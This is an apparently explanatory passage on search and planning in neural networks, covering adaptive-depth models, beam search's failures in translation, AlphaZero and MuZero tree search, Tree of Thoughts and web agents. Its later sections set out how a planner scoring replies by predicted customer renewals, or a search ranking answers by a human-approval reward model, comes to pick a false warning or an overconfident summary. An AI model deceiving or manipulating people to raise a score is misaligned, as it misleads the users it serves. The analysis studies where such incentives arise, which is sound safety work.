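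PonderNet's training loss averages the error over the possible stopping points. Instead of explicitly penalizing each step, it adds a penalty, based on KL divergence, for departing from a preset distribution of stopping times. That distribution still expresses a preference about how long to compute, but the results proved less sensitive to it than to a per-step penalty. With a preset average of ten steps, the network used about three for the odd-or-even problem. After training on strings with up to 48 non-zero entries, it took about five steps on strings with 49 to 96 and was almost always right, while Graves's method did no better than chance.

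### Choosing a depth for each token

Both methods make the total amount of computation hard to predict, which is inconvenient for hardware that processes many tokens together. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) fixed the total in advance and let the network learn how to distribute it. In its best design, every second block of a transformer processes only the 256 tokens, out of 2,048, that a router scores highest. The rest pass to the next block unchanged. A token can skip one block and go through a later one, so the method is closer to skipping blocks than to exiting early.

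One model with 220 million parameters performed slightly better than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same amount of computation, and each training step was over 60 per cent faster. Choosing the tokens at random made performance much worse, so the savings depend on a learned choice. Because a model can't rank tokens it hasn't written yet, Raposo and colleagues trained the router, or a small separate network, to predict whether each token would be among the highest-scoring ones. These predictions were right at least 97 per cent of the time. When generating text, the model uses them to process or skip each token without comparing it with later ones. Skipping a token also affects later predictions, because later tokens can't attend to it at that block.

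*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with a block that a token can pass through several times. One version chooses which tokens continue before each pass, for instance sending all tokens through once, two-thirds of them twice and a third three times. Another fixes each token's number of passes at the start. With up to three passes and the same training computation, the first version averaged 42.6 per cent on six benchmarks and the second 40.0 per cent. This suggests that choosing before each pass helps, though it was also difficult to spread tokens evenly over the different numbers of passes in the second version.

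When trained on the same data as an ordinary transformer, Bae and colleagues' model with at most two passes needed 25 per cent less computation and 19 per cent less time, and was slightly more accurate. A version with up to four passes generated text up to 2.06 times as fast, with a small loss of quality. Bae and colleagues think more important words get more passes, but in their example words like "and" got two passes while moderately important words usually got one.

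### Looped language models

*Looped* language models take the reuse of layers further. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) presents Huginn, a proof-of-concept model that can repeat its central block up to 50 times. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each loop adds computation, because it is another full pass through the block, and memory use, because standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for each loop.

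Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and up to four loops. As in PonderNet, a small *exit gate* estimates the probability of stopping after each loop, but the program stops when the accumulated probability reaches a threshold, without random draws. If the exit probabilities are 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability is 0.2 and then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5, processing of the token stops after the second loop.

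Training this gate can go wrong in much the same way as training a router. Later loops predict better, so they gain weight, learn more and gain still more weight, until every token uses all four. Zhu and colleagues countered this with a bonus for spreading probability over the loops. They then froze the language model and trained the gate alone, using a label for how strongly it should favour continuing:

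label = 1/(1 + exp(−50 × (improvement − 0.005))),

where the improvement is how much the latest loop reduced the prediction error, or zero if it didn't. An improvement of 0.1 gives a label of 0.99. They describe labels near 0 as advice to stop, but with these settings the label can't fall below 0.44, even when a loop achieves nothing. The gate can still stop the model, because exit probabilities accumulate.

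The label describes the loop that has just run, so the gate learns to recognize whether that loop helped. Stopping on that basis assumes the next loop would help about as much.

Varying the depth seems worthwhile. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested Ouro and Huginn on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Choosing the depth for each token gave higher accuracy than a fixed depth at every average number of loops. A new gate that predicted the exit one loop in advance did about as well as Ouro's own. *CHASE* (2026) adapts the Ouro gate to a looped model that isn't a transformer. But a model may need to be trained to stop early. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which normally runs two loops, fell to zero performance when stopped after the first.

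### Is stopping more of a decision than routing?

An exit rule responds to the results of the computation so far, whereas an expert router scores the experts before any of them has run. In Demski's terms, the exit rule is a controller, like a thermostat, rather than a selection process, which would try stopping at both the third and the sixth layer, for example, and keep the better answer. The contrast with routing isn't absolute, because the routers in a Mixture-of-Depths model also read vectors that earlier blocks have changed.

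The trade-off between computation and accuracy takes place mostly during training. The time penalty τ isn't one of the network's inputs. If the penalty became ten times as large after training, Graves's network would take exactly as many steps as before, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' causal test. An engineer can lower Ouro's threshold to save computation, but then the engineer is adapting, not the network. Programmers also set the maximum amount of computation, such as eight layers, four loops or, in most of Graves's experiments, 100 steps.

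### Weighing the benefit of another step

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for whether more computation would help. Suppose a network gives "six" a probability of 0.6 and "noon" 0.4, and a correct answer scores 1. In one case, another step is equally likely to move the probability of "six" to 0.9 or to 0.3. The best answer would then be right with probability 0.9 or 0.7, an average of 0.8, so the step raises the expected score by 0.2. In another case, the answer depends on a random draw whose result hasn't yet appeared in the text, and another step would leave the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. If each step subtracts 0.05 from the score, the network should continue in the first case and stop in the second. The gap between the probabilities is 0.2 in both cases, so a threshold on the gap would make the same decision in both.

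The *value of computation* separates the two cases. *Learning to select computations* (2017) attributes this quantity to Russell and Wefald. It is the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the computing. A system should stop when no available computation has a positive value. To apply this rule at run time, a network would need a forecast of how its answer might change, a value for a better answer, and a penalty for each step in the same units. It would then be comparing predicted results, though the predictions would be about its own probabilities and not the outside world.

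Training can partly substitute for such a forecast. Graves's network predicted the random-looking identification numbers in Wikipedia's code badly, yet took no extra steps on them. It did take extra steps at spaces, and more at commas and full stops. A single number compared with a constant can therefore track the benefit of computing, if training has rewarded that. In Millidge's terms, the weighing is amortized, and it may become unreliable when the penalty for extra steps or the kind of problem changes.

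A system that does forecast usually looks only one step ahead. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) assumes that the system will do no more computation after the next step, which can make it stop too early. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.05, and the first step changes nothing but the second raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9. Taking both steps gives a net gain of 0.2, but a system that evaluates only the first step expects a net loss of 0.05 and stops. Considering every possible continuation would avoid this mistake, but *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that this is generally infeasible.

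Forecasting also uses computation that could have gone into the problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that, for a system that already reasons well, weighing every computation perfectly will often do worse than not weighing them at all, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer. A little weighing may be better than either extreme. In an eight-layer model, stopping early can save at most seven layers, so even a modest forecast could use more computation than it saves.

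## Beam search: searching over output sequences

*Beam search*, which Gwern also lists among the actions internal to a computation, produces multiple candidate results and keeps the better ones. Attention, expert routing and early exit don't do this. They also work inside the network, whereas beam search is part of the surrounding program that turns next-token probabilities into a whole text. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) traces the method's use in language processing back to the 1970s.

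### Several partial outputs at once

The simplest way to generate text is *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so choosing the most probable first token can lead to a less probable output. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while token B has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and produces an output with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although starting with B could have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

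Beam search with a width of k works as follows:

1. Start with one empty output.
2. Extend every unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary, and calculate the probability of each result.
3. Keep the k most probable candidates, including any that are already finished, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the most probable candidate is a finished one, and return it.

With a width of 2, the program keeps both A and B after the first round. In the second round, it compares 0.30 with 0.36 and returns the output that starts with B.

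A beam can still miss the most probable output. If three first tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the third token leads to the most probable output, at 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. But a beam of two discards that token before looking at any continuation. Even so, beam widths of 3 to 5 usually give better results than greedy decoding, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026).

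Beam search compares alternatives at run time using an explicit score. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition the program is an optimizer, though not a learned one, because programmers wrote the search. The answers to the other four questions are more modest. The criterion is *likelihood*, the probability the network gives to a text, which training has shaped to match human writing. The objects compared are strings, so "The train leaves at noon" ranks above "The train leaves at six" if it is the likelier sentence, and no part of the program checks when the train leaves. A programmer sets the beam width and the maximum length, and the beam doesn't widen for a hard sentence. The search affects nothing beyond the text it returns, although a person or another program may act on that text.

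### The most probable translation is often empty

If likelihood were a good criterion, a more thorough search should produce better text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this on machine translation by using an exact search to find the most probable output. They could not check every candidate individually, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token sentences than there are atoms in the observable universe. But every added token lowers an output's probability, so once the search has found a finished translation with a probability of 0.36, it can discard any partial translation below 0.36.

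They ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences, using a transformer that translated them into German. The table compares the results by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations.

| Method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
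| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty translation, containing only the end-of-text marker. Beam search worked because it usually failed to find that output. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, but it still missed the most probable output for 53.6 per cent of sentences, and quality fell because the translations became too short. Meister and colleagues measured a similar decline on 1,000 sentences from an English–French test, where BLEU fell from 36.4 at a width of 5 to 36.3 at 10, 32.8 at 100 and 14.7 at 500.

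Some invented numbers show how an empty output can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose the network gives the end marker a probability of only 0.001 at the first step, and a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The translation's total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the empty output is more probable. A translation of 10 such tokens would have a total of 0.028, well above that of the empty output. This fits the finding that the most probable output was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. In this example the network gives 99.9 per cent of the probability to non-empty outputs, but divides it among a vast number of them. This suggests that an output can be the most probable one even when the network gives it very little probability.

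Stahlberg and Byrne are harsher and treat the result as a failure of the model, which in their words needs "just the right amount of beam search errors". Better training does help, and in a larger and more accurate transformer the share of empty outputs was 25.8 per cent. They also tried to repair the criterion, first by requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, but many were still far too short. Dividing the log probability by the length corrected the lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4 on the roughly half of the test set used for this experiment, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary beam of 10. Exact search beat the beam, scoring 37.9, when they gave it the length of the human translation. Length therefore seems to be most of the problem, though a translation program in real use would not have a human translation to take the length from.

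### What a narrow beam adds to the criterion

Meister and colleagues proposed that a narrow beam succeeds because it favours text that conveys information at an even rate. Linguists call the idea that people prefer such text the *uniform information density* hypothesis. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", for example, the word "that" is optional, but it spreads out the information at the start of the clause. Meister and colleagues measure a token's information by its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The most probable text has the lowest total surprisal, however evenly that surprisal is spread.

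They expressed this as a penalty on the likelihood. For greedy decoding, the score to maximize becomes

log p(y) − λ Σₜ (uₜ − the lowest surprisal available at step t)²,

where y is the text, uₜ is the surprisal of its token at step t, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the example above, the empty output has a surprisal of 6.9, all of it in one step, and the 20-token translation has 0.36 per step and 7.1 in total. If the translation always takes the most probable token, its penalty is zero, whereas the sum for the empty output is (6.9 − 0.36)², or about 43. Even with λ at 0.01, the empty output's total rises to about 7.3, and the translation wins.

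They prove that as λ grows without limit, the highest-scoring text is the one that greedy decoding finds, and that the same holds for beam search with a similar penalty on sets of outputs. The proof explains little, because penalizing every departure from the locally best step nearly restates the algorithm. The experiments are better evidence. With the penalty added, exact search came close to the quality of a good beam, and beam search kept a BLEU score of about 36 even at a width of 500. Translations with more even surprisal also tended to score higher. But the two penalties that measure evenness most directly worked least well, so discouraging very surprising tokens may matter more than evenness itself.

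### How current language models pick tokens

These experiments used translation systems from 2019 and 2020, and most people who use a chatbot today are not using beam search. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider beam search suitable for translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, but less suitable for dialogue and stories. It also tends to produce repetitive text.

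The usual alternative is *sampling*, in which the program draws each token at random according to adjusted probabilities. *Temperature* adjusts them by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. *Top-p* keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If that total is 0.95, applying top-p to the new probabilities removes the third token, and the program draws from the other two with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

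For the reasoning mode of its Qwen3 models, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and warns against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. Claude Opus 5 rejects any change to the standard temperature and top-p settings, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. Developers instead choose an effort level, which affects how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

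Sampling is less of a search than beam search because the program keeps only one version of the text and has no alternatives to compare it with. If a system that samples its tokens does search, the search must happen elsewhere, such as within the network or in the reasoning it writes out.

### The same search with a better score

Some researchers still use beam search on language models, but over whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two scores using the same search. At a width of k, the model generates k possible next steps for each of k partial solutions, and the program keeps the k highest-scoring of the k² results. Each step is about a paragraph long. One score was the model's own likelihood, averaged over the tokens, and the other came from a separate network trained to judge whether a step is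 correct. The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic.

| Model | One sample per step | Width 4, scored by likelihood | One sample per step (second experiment) | Width 4, scored by correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

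Searching by likelihood never helped much and may have done harm, though the losses for Llama and Mistral are uncertain, with standard errors of about 3 points at width 4. In one biology question, a path to the wrong answer had a likelihood score of −3.04 and a path to the right answer scored −3.05, so the program kept the wrong one. Searching by estimated correctness improved results for all three models.

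Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to random errors in the score. Suppose one of n candidates is right and every score has a random error of typical size σ. The best score among the wrong candidates is then too high by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). With 16 candidates that is about 2.3σ, so the right step is reasonably safe only if its true advantage, Δ, is more than 2.3σ. By this reasoning, the largest useful number of candidates is 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), which is about 8 if Δ is twice σ and between 2 and 3 if Δ equals σ.

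The formula explains why a noisy score stops helping, but probably not why searching with one can do worse than drawing a single sample. If the errors were unrelated to whether a step was right, the highest-scoring step would still be at least as likely to be right as one drawn at random. Search does worse only if the score systematically favours certain wrong steps, as likelihood favoured empty translations.

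In both cases, more search made, or seems to have made, the results worse because the program got better at finding outputs that scored high but weren't what its designers wanted. An empty translation is useless, but the program didn't produce it as a way to achieve something else. Neither program had a goal about the world, and the failures were ordinary errors, even though a real search produced them.

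### Searching for human approval

The case is harder when a programmer replaces likelihood with a reward model trained on people's ratings of answers. Suppose the beam contains two summaries of a medical trial. "The evidence is weak" has a probability of 0.36 and "The drug clearly works" has 0.30, so a search by likelihood returns the first. If raters tended to like confident answers, the reward model might give the first summary 0.5 and the second 0.7, and the same search would return the second.

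Only one of the five answers has changed, the one about the criterion. The program still compares alternatives, the alternatives are still strings, a programmer still sets the width, and the output still goes only to whoever reads it. But the score now stands for a reader's reaction, and its errors are more worrying because they can produce text that readers wrongly believe. Errors in likelihood produce empty or repetitive text, which any reader will notice. Yudkowsky's concern about tools that select explanations by their effect on the user applies here, even though nobody designed the program to mislead. A wider beam could make this worse if the reward model is *over-optimized*, meaning that further increases in its score no longer reflect better answers.

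Dalal and colleagues' gains don't show whether an approval score would help or harm, because their second score measured correctness. An approval score would also be hard to use, because people usually rate finished answers and beam search has to score unfinished ones. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which the scores for partial outputs lead the search to discard every output with the right first token before the search is halfway through. For outputs of 40 tokens, this happens at any width up to 2¹⁹, or about 524,000.

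Kenton and colleagues' causal test helps distinguish searching for a high approval score from trying to win approval. If an engineer replaced the reward model with one that rewards caution, the program would return "The evidence is weak". But if readers came to prefer caution and the reward model stayed the same, the program would still return "The drug clearly works".

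## Planning: searching over predicted states of the world

A chess program can compare moves by the positions they lead to, whereas a beam search over sentences doesn't work out what would happen if someone acted on them. Many chess programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*, the last mechanism on Gwern's list, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising ones.

### Tree search in AlphaZero

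DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its two main parts. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, called the *prior*, and a *value*, which estimates how the game will end. A tree search then uses the rules of the game to explore what could follow. Each round of the search, called a *simulation*, has four steps:

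1. *Select*: start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest score, until the path leads to a position that isn't in the tree.
2. *Expand*: add that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate*: run the network on the new position to get its value and the priors for its moves. If the game is over, use the actual result instead.
4. *Back up*: include this value in the running average for every move on the path, and add 1 to the number of times the search has tried each of them.

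The score in the selection step, which *Chess AI* (2021) gives in full, is

score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through move a, P(a) is its prior, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The other term favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried, and C sets how much this matters. C starts at 1.25 and grows so slowly that it is still only 1.29 after 800 simulations.

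Suppose there are three legal moves and the search has run 16 simulations. Values range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Prior | Tries | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 |

The program selects B and follows the tree down to a new position, which the network values at 0.80. B's average rises to (4 × 0.55 + 0.80)/5 = 0.60, and the next simulation will try B again. If the network had valued the position at 0.05, B's average would have dropped to 0.45 and its score to 0.71. The next simulation would then have tried A, which would have had a score of 0.76.

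On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same formula from the opponent's side, so it mostly explores strong replies. Suppose the opponent has two replies to B, one that leaves the program with a value of 0.9 and one that leaves it with 0.2. If 18 of 20 simulations follow the reply that leaves 0.2, the average is 0.27. Traditional chess programs use the *minimax* value, which assumes the opponent always chooses the best reply. In this case it would be 0.2. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because errors in many evaluations tend to cancel out, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the top of the tree.

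When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. During training, the network also learns to imitate the search. If 800 simulations tried the three moves 100, 660 and 40 times, training pushes the priors from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0.125, 0.825 and 0.05. The next search then starts from better priors. In Millidge's terms, this training amortizes a direct optimizer. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, although it examined only about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

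### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero relies on programmers to supply the rules. For many problems outside board games, nobody can write down exactly what each action will do. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a learned *world model*, a component that predicts how a situation will change if the program takes a given action. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

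- one turns what the program has observed, such as a board or the latest frames of a video game, into a *hidden state*, which is a large set of numbers;
- one takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state;
- one takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy for the next action.

The tree search is much the same as before, but it expands the tree with the learned model. MuZero uses the real game's rules to exclude illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, and it avoids them only to the extent that the network has learned to give them low probability. It may also continue past the end of a game.

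To train these functions, the training program takes a position from a recorded game, feeds in the next five actions that the player took, and compares the predictions at each step with what was recorded. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters,

loss = Σₖ (error in reward + error in value + error in policy), for k from 0 to 5.

MuZero's policy is trained to match the distribution of moves that the tree search produced at each step. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the real board or screen. If two rooms in a video game differ only in their wallpaper, and the player should walk right to collect a key in both, MuZero can represent them by the same numbers. If the key is on the left in one room, using the same numbers for both would make MuZero's predictions worse.

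In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave each program up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, MuZero still kept up with the program that had the exact rules. In 42 of 57 Atari video games, MuZero beat the best earlier program, which doesn't plan. But extra search helped far less in Atari than in Go, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, when the policy alone decides the move.

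These hidden states still count as predicted states of the world, because each one encodes a prediction of what will follow from an action. However, they are harder to read than a chess position, and training does not optimize them to be readable.

### A reply and its results

The difference between beam search and planning depends on what the score describes. *Sequence search* scores an output as an output, for instance as a fluent sentence or a correct proof. *World-state search* scores what the program predicts will happen if someone uses the output. For a situation s and a possible output y, the two choose:

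- sequence search: the y with the highest S(s, y), where S rates the output itself;
- world-state search: the y with the highest Σ_z P(z | s, y) × U(z), where z is a state that might follow, P is its predicted probability, and U is how desirable it is.

Suppose a customer tells a software company that her team hardly uses the product and may cancel, and asks whether there is a cheaper plan. A program has three candidate replies. In its model of customers, someone who believes that cancelling will delete the team's files renews with probability 0.9. Anyone else renews with probability 0.4, or 0.5 if the company offers a free month. The table's false warning that cancelling deletes files persuades 80 per cent of customers, so the predicted chance of renewal with that reply is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

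| Reply | Score as a reply | Predicted chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the cheaper plan and explains how to cancel | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Offers a free month but doesn't answer the question | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Warns, falsely, that cancelling will delete the files | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Given the same candidates, a sequence search returns the honest answer, while a world-state search for renewals returns the false warning, even though nobody programmed it to lie.

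### Where the incentive to manipulate comes from

In the search for renewals, a reply gets credit if it leads customers to believe something that makes them renew, whether or not the belief is true. In the search for a good reply, the scores would stay the same however customers reacted. That search could still return a false warning if the scorer mistook it for helpful advice, but the warning's effect on customers would play no part in the choice.

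Cutting causal links, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, shows the difference between the two searches. If the customer's contract had already renewed for another year, all three replies would have the same predicted result, and the search for renewals would not rank the false warning above the others. If the company instead sent all its customers a copy of their files, the false belief would no longer affect renewals. The predicted chance of renewal after the warning would drop to 0.40, and the program would offer the free month. So the program selected the false belief only as a means to a renewal. The search for a good reply would return the honest answer in every case.

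An obvious repair, penalizing replies for deception, also rewards falsehoods that are hard to detect. Suppose the score falls by 1 whenever a customer discovers that a reply was false. If half of all customers would find out, the false warning scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which is lower than the free month's score. But if only a tenth would find out, the warning scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is higher.

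The company could instead have someone remove every false reply before the search begins. The program would then offer the customer the free month rather than tell her about the cheaper plan. That offer is honest but avoids her question. Filtering the replies limits how the program can act on the incentive, but doesn't remove the incentive.

A learned model could make the problem harder to notice. If the model were like MuZero's, but trained to predict renewals rather than describe customers, an engineer might not be able to identify any number in it that represents the belief about deleted files. The engineer might see only that one reply has a predicted renewal rate of 0.80.

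### Planning on a closed board

By this definition, AlphaZero performs world-state search, and it predicts how another player will respond. But it has no incentive to upset or tire its opponent, because its search gives a move no credit for those effects. It represents a chess position by the pieces, recent positions, castling rights and a few counters, and it searches only over legal moves.

AlphaZero also uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, so it generally predicts that the opponent will find any strong reply it has found itself. A program with a model of one careless player would benefit more from setting traps. Suppose a trap wins if the player misses it, which happens 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise leaves the program with a value of 0.4. The trap is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, so the program would choose it over a sound move worth 0.6. This exploits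 the player's mistaken belief, but the rules allow it and the effects end with the game.

More search time doesn't let AlphaZero plan beyond the game it is playing, and its network's knowledge is limited to that game too. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero's design learned chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

A planner that predicts states therefore has an incentive to manipulate people only if those states reflect how people will react, its score depends on those reactions, and at least one candidate can change them. The false warning meets all three conditions, unlike any move on AlphaZero's board.

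### Searching through thoughts

Language models make the boundary less clear, because they can describe states of the world in text, which is also what they output. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 search over *thoughts*, pieces of text that each make one step towards a solution. A state in this search is the original problem plus the thoughts so far.

One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player must use four numbers once each to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution takes three thoughts:

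1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

At each step, the model proposed several thoughts and rated each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", based on whether it could reach 24. The program kept the five best. Sometimes the model looked briefly ahead, for example by adding 5, 5 and 14 to get 24.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 succeeded 4 per cent of the time when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning, and 9 per cent when the program took the most common answer from 100 attempts. The tree search solved 74 per cent, or 45 per cent when it kept only one candidate per step. About 60 per cent of the single attempts could no longer succeed after the first equation, so much of the gain probably came from not having to commit to that equation.

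This is sequence search, even though it looks ahead. The remaining numbers are a state of the puzzle, but arithmetic fully determines them, and the score depends only on whether the working can lead to a correct answer, not on what anyone does with that answer. Yao and colleagues also used the method to write short passages, where the model voted on which plan and which draft were best. Those votes also assessed the text rather than its effect on a reader.

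Tree of Thoughts still helps some newer models. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, tested two small Qwen models on five kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and stacking blocks. Tree of Thoughts raised the average success rate from 55.1 to 72.5 per cent for the weaker model and from 69.0 to 81.8 per cent for the stronger one.

The paper's own method reached 75.9 and 84.2 per cent with fewer checks. When a checker rejects a partial solution, it identifies earlier decisions that can't be part of any valid answer. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, for example, starting with 1 + 3 = 4 makes 24 impossible. The program returns directly to that decision, rules it out, and can then find 6/(1 − 3/4) = 24. The checker makes the search more efficient, but the score still measures whether the solution is valid.

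### A language model as its own world model

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, use a language model as both an agent and a world model. The model proposes actions and, with a different prompt, predicts the state that would follow each one. Monte Carlo tree search then explores the predicted states.

Its selection rule is the older

score(a) = Q(a) + w × √(ln N / N(a)),

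where w sets the amount of exploration. Unlike AlphaZero's formula, as *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) points out, this exploration term doesn't use a prior from a policy network. With w = 1 and N = 20, an action tried twice gets a bonus of 1.22, and one tried ten times gets 0.55.

In the block-stacking task, suppose the goal is to have the red block on the blue one, the blue block on the yellow one, and the yellow block on the table. Only the red block is out of place, and the robot arm is holding it. The arrangement the model predicts for "stack red on blue" meets all three conditions, while the one it predicts for "put red on the table" meets two. The program gives the first action more credit for its predicted arrangement, regardless of how well either instruction reads.

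The full score also includes a sequence score, the log probability of the action's text. Hao and colleagues found this part more reliable near the goal than far from it. In mathematics problems, the state is a set of intermediate results and an action is a further question to answer, so the search is closer to Tree of Thoughts. One possible score for a step in these problems is the model's consistency. If the model gives the same answer in 7 of 10 attempts, the step gets 0.7.

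The method, using LLaMA-33B, a model from early 2023, solved an average of 64 per cent of block-stacking problems that needed two, four or six steps. The same model solved almost none when it wrote out a plan without searching. Besides predicting states, the method added a tree search and a direct check against the goal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the predictions alone helped.

No real block moves during the search, so an error in one description can carry over into all the later ones. If the model leaves out a green block on top of the blue one, it may plan to stack the red block where there is no room. But like chess, this is a closed world. The program compares actions by their predicted results, but it can't manipulate anyone by moving described blocks.

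### Consequences without predicted states

In the customer example, the program had a model of what customers believe. A company could instead collect thousands of past replies, record which customers later renewed, and train a network to estimate the chance of renewal directly from the text. If 80 per cent of customers who received a false warning about their files went on to renew, the network would learn to score such warnings at about 0.80. A search using that score would return the same false reply as the planner.

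The score stands for a consequence, even though the program feeds text into a scorer and keeps the text with the highest score, as in sequence search. The network has learned to estimate the whole sum in the formula for world-state search, Σ_z P(z | s, y) × U(z), without calculating any state z. In Millidge's terms, it has amortized the prediction.

The two programs behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the company starts sending customers copies of their files, and engineers add this to the planner's model. The planner stops using the warning immediately, while the learned scorer keeps giving the warning 0.80 until someone retrains the scorer on newer records. The scorer is also less likely to find a new kind of deception, because its estimates become unreliable for replies unlike those in its records. A planner with a good enough model of customers could predict that a new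 lie would succeed before anyone had tried it.

The scorer can also treat a correlation as an effect. For example, sales staff may have given the warning mainly to long-standing customers, 80 per cent of whom would have renewed anyway. The scorer would then give a higher score to a reply that deceives people without even increasing renewals.

The claim that only world-state search creates an incentive to manipulate holds when the text scorer measures qualities such as accuracy or relevance, but not when the scorer was trained on what people did after reading the text, because their reactions have then already shaped the score. The search program could be identical in both cases, so an engineer has to know what data the scorer was trained on to tell them apart.

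### Web agents that simulate before acting

*Web agents* are language-model systems that carry out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and submitting forms. Many just read the current page and produce the next action. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares this to a breadth-first search in which the candidates are only implicit in the model, so an observer can't easily tell whether the model compared any alternatives.

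Other systems predict the results of several actions before choosing one. *R-WoM* (2025) traces this approach to WebDreamer (2024), which uses a language model to predict the outcome of each candidate action, then uses a language model as a judge to score the predicted outcomes. The approach is attractive because some website actions, such as payments, are hard to undo. However, *WebSynthesis* (2025) cautions that it depends heavily on how realistic the world model is, which limits its reliability for planning on live sites. *R-WoM* tries to reduce invented and outdated predictions by letting the model look up relevant information. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) also uses the world model earlier, to help the agent propose candidate plans.

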